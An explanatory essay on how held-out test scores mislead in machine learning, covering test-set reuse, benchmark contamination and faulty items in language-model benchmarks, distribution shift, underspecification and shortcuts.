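Reviews of brain imaging studies disagree about how sound the studies are. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, from 2025, found that only 2 of 44 studies met all three of its standards of rigour. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, from April 2026, rated 85 of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage. The 2026 review judged only leakage, using what each study reported about its splits. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that most surveys are based on papers and not code, so they miss errors that appear only in the code. The figure of 85 out of 91 is therefore probably too favourable.

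### Choosing models by their test scores

A held-out score can also be wrong without any data leak if people use the test set to choose between models. Suppose 100 networks all have a true accuracy of 0.90 and make independent errors on 10,000 test images. Each score has a standard error of 0.003, and the highest of the 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the highest-scoring network would score about 0.9075. With only 1,000 test images, it would score about 0.924.

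This inflation grows slowly if the engineers fix all k networks before they look at any score. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, there is then at least a 95% chance that every one of the k scores lies within

```
sqrt( ln(40k) / (2m) )
```

of the network's true accuracy, where m is the number of test examples. With 10,000 examples the margin is 2.0 points for 100 networks and 2.5 points for 10,000.

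In practice engineers look at the scores and then decide what to try next. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, shows that the guarantee then becomes exponentially worse in k. A simple strategy shows how this can happen:

1. Take a test set of 10,000 examples whose labels are coin tosses, so that no model can truly do better than 50%.
2. Generate 1,000 models that guess at random, and ask for the test score of each.
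3. Reverse the answers of every model that scored below 50%.
4. Combine all 1,000 models by majority vote.

The best single guesser scores about 51.6%. The vote scores about 60%, because each model is now right slightly more than half the time on this test set, and voting combines these small advantages. With 10,000 guessers, the vote would score about 79% on the test set but 50% on new examples. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives the size of this bias as up to sqrt(k/n) for k queries and n test examples, so the test set is worthless once the number of queries approaches the number of examples.

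On small datasets, ordinary choices are enough to distort a held-out score. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this on 2,047 tabular datasets with a median of 1,901 rows. Choosing the model by its score on the test data raised the AUROC by 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten seeds raised it by 0.045. The effect of choosing the seed vanished by 5,000 examples, but some of the effect of choosing the model remained at 100,000, which Roth attributes to real differences between the models.

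### The reusable hold-out

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to limit the damage in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the engineer and the hold-out set. For each model the engineer submits, it

- compares the model's score on the training set with its score on the hold-out set,
- returns the training score if the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds some random noise,
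- otherwise returns the hold-out score, also with noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget,
- and stops answering when the budget runs out.

An engineer who uses Thresholdout on models that do not overfit learns only that their hold-out scores are close to their training scores. In the coin-toss example, the guessers' scores on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hold-out examples would typically differ by 0.007. With a threshold of 0.03 and little noise, Thresholdout would nearly always return the training score. If the engineer used those scores to decide which guessers to reverse, the vote would be fitted to the training set, and its accuracy on the hold-out set would stay near 50%.

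The mathematical guarantee comes from the noise, which makes the algorithm differentially private. Changing any one hold-out example changes the probability of any set of answers by at most a factor of e^ε. Dwork and colleagues prove that ε = 2B/(σn), for a budget B, a noise level σ and n hold-out examples. With n = 10,000, noise of about one percentage point (σ = 0.01) and a budget of 50, ε is 1. Telling 0.900 from 0.903 requires much less noise. At σ = 0.001, the budget must fall to 5 to keep ε at 1.

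This may be one reason why few people use it. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that the ordinary hold-out is still the normal method in benchmarks, competitions and product testing. Another reason is that ordinary reuse turned out to do less harm than the theory allows.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same two public test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, following the original labelling instructions. They then tested published models, from AlexNet to the best of the time, on the new images.

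Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 images, sampling error explains about one point at most. Recht and colleagues split the rest into an adaptivity gap, caused by tuning models to the old test set, and a distribution gap, caused by systematic differences between the old and new images.

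If the adaptivity gap were the main cause, later models should lose more, since their designers had more years of test scores to learn from. The opposite happened. On ImageNet the new accuracy was close to

```
new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points
```

so each point gained on the old test set came with 1.11 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. AlexNet lost 12.5 points on ImageNet, compared with 10.7 for the best model. (Roth cites the same drop as evidence that reuse had inflated the original scores, but Recht and colleagues concluded that this was unlikely.)

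They suspected instead that the new images were slightly harder. Workers had judged whether each candidate image showed its supposed class, and the selection frequency is the share who said yes. Choosing only the easiest candidates brought the accuracies back almost exactly to their original values. But in the main ImageNet replication they had already matched the selection frequencies of the old images, so it wasn't obvious why the new ones should be harder.

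Logan Engstrom and colleagues' explanation in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) is that a handful of workers gives only a noisy estimate of an image's true selection frequency, the share of all workers who would accept it. Suppose ten workers judge each image and it passes if at least eight accept it. A clear image that 90% of all workers would accept passes 93% of the time, while an ambiguous one that 60% would accept passes 17% of the time. If the pool has three ambiguous images for every clear one, 35% of the images that pass are ambiguous.

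The old ImageNet images had already been through one such filter, so fewer of them were ambiguous. Matching the measured frequencies therefore produced a new set with lower true frequencies than the old one. At least part of the drop comes from this mistake in matching and would have occurred even if nobody had reused the test set.

The preserved ranking is good evidence that comparisons on the old test sets were mostly right and that ten years of progress was real. It doesn't rule out overfitting, because an equal amount in every model would leave the order unchanged, but that is hard to believe of models with such different histories. The ranking also held only for clear differences. The fourth-best model on the old ImageNet set came first on the new one and the previous winner came third, though their accuracies on the new set were the same to one decimal place.

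The drop is a reason to be cautious about absolute scores, because a score such as 83% depends on how the dataset's makers filtered their images. A slightly different filter would have produced a noticeably different score. The models' ranking stayed the same on near-identical data, but that doesn't show how they would behave under larger changes.

### Why reuse did less harm than the theory allows

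Kaggle, which runs prediction contests, scores entrants repeatedly on one test set and then compares them on another that they have not used. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle contests as clear evidence of overfitting to the reused set. But a large 2019 study of Kaggle by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of substantial overfitting, according to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). The earlier examples were probably real but not typical. The 2025 paper also checked hyperparameter searches for overtuning, which happens when a search moves to settings that score better on validation data but do worse on new data. It found none in about 60% of searches.

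One explanation, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, is that networks trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes. Their scores are therefore correlated, which limits how much luck can raise the best score, as a shared split does in a hyperparameter search. For the 100 networks above, a correlation of 0.9 would cut the excess from 0.0075 to 0.0024.

*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* gives another explanation for why reusing a test set can cause little overfitting. When there are only two classes, learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, but with ImageNet's 1,000 classes it rules out just one possibility. Neither explanation gives much reassurance about a test set of 200 patients and two possible diagnoses.

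### Test questions in the training data of language models

For language models, leakage usually means contamination, where the training data include the test questions, often with their answers. This happens because benchmarks are public and developers train on text from the public web. Developers try to remove the test items by searching for long strings of matching words, but this can miss paraphrases and translations. Outsiders usually can't search the training data.

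But they can write new questions. GSM8k is a benchmark of school arithmetic problems released in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the same style without help from any language model. A model that does much better on GSM8k than on GSM1k has probably learned something specific to the GSM8k problems.

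Comparing a model's scores on GSM8k and on new problems reveals contamination only if the new problems are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues matched the two sets on the number of steps and the size of the answers. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 of the new ones. Two language models released too early to have GSM8k in their training data also scored about the same on both sets.

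Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k, and several families, including Phi and Mistral, showed a gap at almost every size. At an accuracy of 80%, the difference between two sets of about 1,200 problems has a standard error of 1.6 points, so chance could explain a gap of 2 points but not one of 8. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k problems tended to have larger gaps (r² = 0.36), which suggests that memorisation was part of the cause. The leading models of 2024 showed almost no gap.

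A model can show a small gap even if its training data were contaminated, because contamination inflates a score only on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strongest models could solve problems like those in GSM8k without having trained on it. A model with a large gap may still be able to solve many new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved over half of them.

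Auditors can also compare a model's accuracy on leaked and clean questions from the old test, if they know which ones overlap with the training data. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) did this for WSI-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images of tissue, and reported accuracies 3 to 8 points higher on leaked questions than on clean ones. Some of these comparisons involve very few questions. On microscopy questions, the model got 71.8% of 78 leaked ones and 64.3% of 14 clean ones right, so one more correct answer among the 14 would have almost closed the gap. The leaked and clean questions may also differ in difficulty, so matched new questions are better evidence.

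### Faulty test items

The answers in a test set can be wrong, and these errors matter most when models score close to the top. If 2% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a perfect model would score 98%, and a model that scored 99% would have to reproduce some of the errors. The same errors would hardly affect a comparison between models that score 60% and 70%.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. In each task, a model must fix a described fault in a public software project so that a set of hidden tests passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the audited tasks.

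Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that required details missing from the description, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions. Another 18.8% had tests for features that were not in the description, and 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Tasks with broken tests are much more likely to end up in that group, so the figure is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, and did not cover the other 362. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time.

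OpenAI looked for contamination because some models solved tasks that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, its written reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description didn't, and linked it to a later version of the software. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three models could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some tasks.

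This proves that some tasks were in the training data, but not how much this contamination raised the scores. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 near-impossible tasks only because of what it had memorised, they account for 6.2 points of its score. Contamination may have helped on other tasks too, while the broken tests pushed the score down. These two errors partly cancel, and the score alone is not enough to separate them.

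OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. According to the news site NeuronFeed, a later OpenAI audit also found serious flaws in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

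## Does a good held-out score predict good performance when conditions change?

Even without leaks or faulty labels, a held-out score measures performance only on data from the same source as the training data. A released network is usually used on other data too, such as scans from a new hospital. Studies of hundreds of image classifiers found that the networks with the best held-out scores also did best when the data changed in this way. Other experiments trained one network many times and got nearly identical held-out scores, but very different accuracies under new conditions. Both results are sound, and they conflict less than they seem to, because the first comes from comparing many different classifiers and the second from comparing repeated training runs of one network.

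### Accuracy before and after a shift

When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set, every model lost accuracy but the ranking hardly changed. Two later studies looked for the same pattern under larger shifts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted accuracy on a held-out set against accuracy on a shifted set for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks.

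The points often lie close to a curve, which becomes a straight line if both accuracies go through the probit transform. The probit of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. It stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where a small change in accuracy is harder to achieve. The relation is then

```
Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b
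```

If the slope were 1 and the intercept −0.5, for example, a model with a held-out accuracy of 0.95 (probit 1.645) would have a probit of 1.145 under the new conditions, or an accuracy of 0.87. A model with a held-out accuracy of 0.90 (probit 1.282) would fall to a probit of 0.782, or an accuracy of 0.78. The better model would stay ahead, and its lead would grow from five points to nine, but both models would make more than twice as many errors as before.

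The table shows some of Miller and colleagues' fits. R² is the share of the variation in the transformed accuracies on shifted data that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
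| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, settings, training time or number of training images only moved it along the line. An engineer who raised the held-out score in any of these ways could therefore expect a better score under the shift too. The relation in the last row of the table is much weaker than the others and leaves almost half of the variation unexplained.

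Miller and colleagues partly explain this with a simple model. Two classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions, and a linear classifier separates them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves their centres in a random direction. They prove that classifiers' accuracies before and after the shift lie near a line with slope α/γ, and that deviations from the line shrink like 1/√d. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction a given classifier uses, so this movement barely affects its accuracy.

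The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. It also predicts that an accuracy of 50% stays at 50%, so it does not explain an intercept such as −0.5.

### Effective robustness

If shifted accuracy rises with held-out accuracy anyway, a rise in shifted accuracy alone doesn't show that a new training method makes networks more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore measure how far a model lies above the line. With β(x) for the shifted accuracy that the line predicts at a held-out accuracy of x, the effective robustness of a model f is

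```
ρ(f) = accuracy of f under shift − β(held-out accuracy of f)
```

In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 0.80 on held-out data to 0.75 under the shift, and another's falls from 0.90 to 0.76. On the illustrative line above, a held-out accuracy of 0.80 predicts 0.63 under the shift, so the first model has an effective robustness of 12 points. The second model's predicted accuracy is 0.78, so its effective robustness is −2 points, even though it is more accurate than the first under both conditions.

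A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained on deliberately altered images, scoring each on the worst of several neighbouring video frames. On one video dataset, these networks averaged 6.7 points above the line that predicts this score from ordinary accuracy. But ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than a normally trained ResNet-50. They had lost so much ordinary accuracy that the line predicted an even lower score.

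Few methods raised a model's accuracy on natural shifts (new, unmodified images) above the level predicted from its held-out score. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, but this did not always help. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes scored 2.1 points above the predicted level and one trained on a billion Instagram images scored 1.5 points above it, but one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection scored 0.23 points below.

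### Equal scores, different behaviour

The second body of evidence comes from training the same network repeatedly. Underspecification is the situation in which one learning procedure yields models with equal held-out scores but different behaviour elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for it in several fields with the same design:

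1. Train a set of models that differ only in something arbitrary, usually the seed.
2. Confirm that their held-out scores are nearly equal.
3. Score them all on a stress test, which probes one stated requirement.
4. Check whether the differences are larger than chance would produce and whether the held-out scores predict them.

For image classification, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The table gives each set's mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

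| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast strongly altered | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Brightness strongly altered | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Their accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do well on pixelated ones.

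D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test set, but a statistical test that allowed for this still showed a difference (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a network for skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Their accuracies varied between skin types, but chance could explain this for all but one of the types tested (p = 0.03), and one such result is not surprising when several types are tested.

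The widest differences come from language tasks. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs.

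McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a dataset built to catch models that use a few crude rules. One such rule is to answer "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first. This rule fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, where the subject and object change places, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

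The models performed fairly consistently on five of the six main HANS categories. Nearly all the variation between them was on pairs with the same words in a different order, for which the word-matching rule gives the wrong answer. An engineer who fine-tuned BERT once and checked only its MNLI score would not have known how well the model handled those pairs.

### Shortcuts

The word-matching rule is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model is used. A random held-out set contains the same shortcut, so a model that relies on it gets a good score.

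D'Amour and colleagues cite a well-known medical case from a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they judged cancerous. A doctor's judgement may use information that the photograph lacks, so the ink can improve the diagnosis on both training and held-out images. But the network is meant to help with diagnosis before any doctor has marked the lesion.

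In this case the best possible held-out score requires the shortcut, so networks trained with different seeds will all tend to learn it. In other cases the training data contain two or more features that predict the label about equally well. If nearly all photographs of birds show them in natural surroundings, a network can recognise either the bird or the background, and which one it learns may depend on the seed. Training several copies with different seeds helps to tell these cases apart. If all the copies fail by the same amount under a shift, they probably share a shortcut that improves accuracy on the training data. Large differences under the shift between copies with equal held-out accuracy suggest underspecification.

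But agreement between a few seeds is weak evidence that the data allow only one solution, because new seeds may not reveal all the alternatives. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several models together and added a penalty that pushed them to respond to different features of the input. In one case, three models that answered questions about photographs gave the same answers on most training and validation data but relied on different parts of the picture.

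The missing information has to come from outside the held-out score. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted ten-year survival from the records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. For some changes of cancer stage, a neural network and a model built from decision trees both predicted better survival at a more advanced stage, with everything else held fixed. The two models also gave very different curves, although both were trained on the same data. Vallon and colleagues asked clinicians which features should push the prediction in only one direction and built those constraints into the tree model. The constraints did not worsen its performance, so the held-out score had given no reason to prefer the plausible model to the implausible one.

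### Why both findings hold

The line describes models of very different accuracy. Miller and colleagues compared logistic regression with state-of-the-art networks, and models trained on 1% of the data with models trained on 80%, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared copies with almost the same accuracy. Held-out scores can closely predict performance under changed conditions across a wide range of accuracy and still be useless for choosing between models that score almost the same.

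For the illustrative line, R² depends on how much the models' held-out accuracies vary. Suppose these accuracies centre on 0.90, with about two thirds of them between 0.75 and 0.97. Their probits then have a standard deviation of 0.6. If the models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.06 in probits, R² is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.0036), or 0.99. If we include only models with held-out accuracies very close to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.001, R² falls to about 0.01, even though the line and the scatter are unchanged. Most of these models will score between 0.75 and 0.82 under the shift, and their held-out scores are almost no help in predicting which will score 0.75.

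Small differences in held-out score between seeds may not reflect differences in true error. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on a paraphrase-recognition task. Test error varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but most of this came from the particular examples in the test set. The estimated variation in true error was 0.21 points. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores were 0.09 points better than average on the test set. The larger BERT was much less stable, with an estimated true variation of 2.08 points, so a poor validation score could identify a bad run of that model.

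The narrow range accounts for a few points of difference, but not for the 66 points on HANS. The kind of shift matters too. Taori and colleagues and D'Amour and colleagues both tested models on ObjectNet, and their results there agree. The line fits well across standard models of varying accuracy (r² = 0.95), and the copies of ResNet-50 differed by only 0.2 points. ObjectNet changes many things at once, including background, viewpoint and object position, which probably evens out the differences between equally accurate copies.

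HANS changes one thing, which its makers chose because models trained on MNLI were likely to depend on it. Miller and colleagues' proof requires the shift to be independent of the classifier, so it doesn't apply here. They note that the relation between held-out and shifted accuracy can become highly non-linear if somebody who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift. A good held-out score is thus better evidence of performance under a broad, incidental change of conditions than under a change that removes one particular shortcut.

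### Where the relation weakens or reverses

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. The worst was Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images used to train models to detect tumours. Its shifted test images come from a hospital absent from the training data, and hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The range remained wide when they averaged each model over ten training runs, so random seeds were not the only cause. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the relation between accuracy at the familiar hospitals and accuracy at the new one. Training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced the variation but did not remove it.

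Random noise was another exception. When the researchers added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, the R² between held-out scores and scores on the noisy images was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as real images, as their theory predicts. A held-out score can therefore predict performance on new photographs better than performance under a seemingly simple artificial change.

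In some datasets a better held-out score comes with worse accuracy under the shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals in several real datasets. A simple example shows how they can arise. Suppose the shape of an animal gives the right answer for 90% of images everywhere, while the background gives it for 95% of the training images but only 50% of the images in use. A model that goes by the background for a share w of the images, and by shape for the rest, has these accuracies:

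```
in-distribution:  0.90 + 0.05w
under shift:      0.90 − 0.40w
```

Accuracy in use falls by eight points for every point gained on the held-out set. An engineer who picks the model with the best held-out score will get one that relies entirely on the background, and its accuracy will fall from 95% before the shift to 50% after it.

Reversals may be more common than the published lines suggest. Teney, Oh and colleagues point out that many studies of shifted data use in-distribution scores to choose which models to keep. If the models that perform best on shifted data have slightly lower in-distribution scores, these studies discard them before testing them on that data.

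The choice of benchmark may also hide cases where models with higher held-out accuracy do worse after a shift. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that on many popular benchmarks the two accuracies rise together because the shifts do not make any shortcut harmful. If a shortcut is as useful after the shift as before, models do not lose accuracy by relying on it. If this is right, the trend depends on which shifts researchers happened to collect. An engineer who expects a similar shift can still use it, but needs separate evidence that the shift will be similar.

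### Subgroup failures behind a good average

A linear relationship between held-out accuracy and accuracy on a shifted test set can hold for the set as a whole but fail for some of the people or objects in it. Suppose one model is right for 80% of both common and uncommon cases at a new hospital. A second model, with a better held-out score, is right for 92% of the common cases, which make up 70% of the patients, but for only 70% of the uncommon ones. Its overall accuracy is higher, at about 85%, but it is less accurate than the first model for the 30% of patients with uncommon cases.

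In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared many models on common benchmarks to find groups of shifted examples on which the models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. Their method, OODSelect, sometimes found groups that contained more than half of the shifted test set. *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that chest X-ray models that diagnosed better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged centre of the chest.

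A search for examples that break a rule will usually find some, even if only by luck. Luck is an unlikely explanation here because Salaudeen and colleagues report that the examples in a group share a recognisable meaning, and a group that covers half of a test set is too big to be a few odd cases. They also separated the examples that the models most often got wrong, to avoid mistaking hard images for the effect of a shortcut. But their method needs labels for the shifted data and a large collection of models, so a team with one network and no labels from the new hospital cannot use it.

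An engineer who already knows which subgroups matter can score each one separately, but this works only if each subgroup has enough examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for correcting shortcuts and chose settings by the average accuracy over subgroups in the validation data. In all but one of its datasets, the rare subgroups had only two examples each. The validation scores were much too high and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings. A network that is right half the time on a subgroup has a one-in-four chance of getting both examples right, so in a search over 50 settings that each produce such a network, about 12 would get a perfect score on that subgroup by luck.

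More recently, Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposed a way to find the neglected examples without subgroup labels. He reasons that a network handles most of its training images by a shared rule, such as the background, and fits the exceptions one by one, which should make those fits more fragile. He therefore alters every training image in the same way and marks the ones whose predicted class changes. On Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which most backgrounds match the bird's land or water habitat, ordinary training gave 57.3% accuracy on the worst subgroup. Giving the marked images more influence in a second training run raised this to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true subgroups were known. However, the link between bird and background in Waterbirds is artificially strong, and exceptions to a weaker pattern may be harder to detect this way.

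### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a team has thousands of images from a new hospital but no diagnoses for them, it can't compute the network's accuracy there. It can still measure how confident the network is on those images, or how often two networks agree on them.

A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. A well-calibrated network is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. Networks are often overconfident, so the usual methods for estimating accuracy on new images correct for this with the held-out set. One method, in its simplest form, takes the held-out accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence between the held-out set and the new images. If the held-out accuracy is 0.90 and average confidence falls from 0.94 to 0.86, the estimate is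 0.82. Another method finds the confidence level that 90% of the held-out examples exceed, matching the held-out accuracy, and uses the share of new images above that level as the estimate.

Accuracy on new images can also be estimated from how often networks agree. Two networks that give different answers for the same image cannot both be right, so more disagreement suggests more errors. One version of this method assumes that agreement between pairs of networks follows the same probit line as accuracy. Suppose one pair agrees on 95% of held-out images and 87% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 90% and 78%. These figures give a line with a slope of about 1 and an intercept of about −0.5, and finding it requires no labels for the new images. A network that is 93% accurate on held-out images should then be about 84% accurate on the new ones.

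*ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods of this kind by how well they ranked performance under shift. For each of the seven categories in PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reported the rank correlation between estimated and true performance. The agreement method's correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.92 and were the highest of five methods in five categories. The thresholded-confidence method's ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, and a third method's from only 0.28 to 0.51. A high rank correlation means that the order is mostly right, but the estimated accuracies may still be too high or too low.

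The same methods failed on datasets whose subgroups involve a strong shortcut. Their estimates worked on PACS, whose categories are also subgroups but don't involve a strong shortcut. *ODP-Bench* therefore attributes the failures to the shortcuts rather than to subgroups in general.

Agreement between networks is a less reliable guide to accuracy when they share a shortcut, because they then make the same mistakes. On average, two of McCoy and colleagues' models agreed on 93.1% of the held-out MNLI sentence pairs, though each model was right on only about 84%. All 100 models gave the wrong answer for 526 of the 9,815 pairs. The problem is more extreme on HANS, where answers are scored only as "implies" or not, so two models that both score 0% on the swapped sentences agree on every one of them.

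Disagreement between networks can rise under a shift and still understate the error rate, as the figures from D'Amour and colleagues show. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet images, where the error rate was 24%. On ObjectNet they disagreed on 51%, but the error rate was 74%. The disagreement rate was therefore 8 percentage points too low as an estimate of the error rate before the shift and 23 points too low after it. The line method corrects for a constant difference on the probit scale, but not for a new shortcut that all the networks share.

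A network's confidence can also become unreliable when conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues compared two of their retina networks and found almost the same calibration on every camera type in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a new camera. A correction learned from the held-out set would work about equally well for both networks on the familiar cameras, but not on the new one.

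Any method that estimates accuracy without labels has to assume something about how the labels relate to the new images. The same X-rays, with the same marks in the corner, could come from a hospital where the marks indicate disease or from one where they don't. The network would produce the same outputs for both hospitals, but its accuracy would differ. A small labelled sample avoids this assumption. If doctors diagnose 200 randomly chosen patients from the new hospital and the network is right on 80% of them, the accuracy estimate has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Unlabelled estimates are more useful for noticing a problem between such checks, or for deciding which hospital to check first.

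### Pretrained and language models

Most of these experiments used networks that are small by current standards, and the line is harder to define for newer ones. A model trained on a large part of the public web has no single source that counts as in-distribution, and it may have trained on images or text like those in the shifted test. Miller and colleagues still used "in-distribution" to mean the data for the specific task, and their results were mixed. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images were more accurate but stayed on the original line. Those fine-tuned on wildlife camera images formed a different line. ImageNet networks applied to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning lost less accuracy than the original line predicted. Two CLIP models, which learned to match web images with captions, were slightly above that line.

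Pretraining raises accuracy under many shifts, but it doesn't remove underspecification. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on images with altered contrast, yet its copies varied more than twice as much. D'Amour and colleagues also pretrained a large BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All the models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary task, but the correlation between their choices and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to be alike, so an engineer who fine-tunes somebody else's model may inherit a shortcut and not find it by fine-tuning with more seeds.

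Repeating this experiment on a large current model would mean pretraining it five times, which is rarely affordable. Repeated fine-tuning takes far less compute, but it only shows the differences that arise after pretraining. The size of the effect in the largest models is therefore uncertain. The 66-point range on HANS is a poor guide to it, since newer models may handle swapped subjects and objects correctly.

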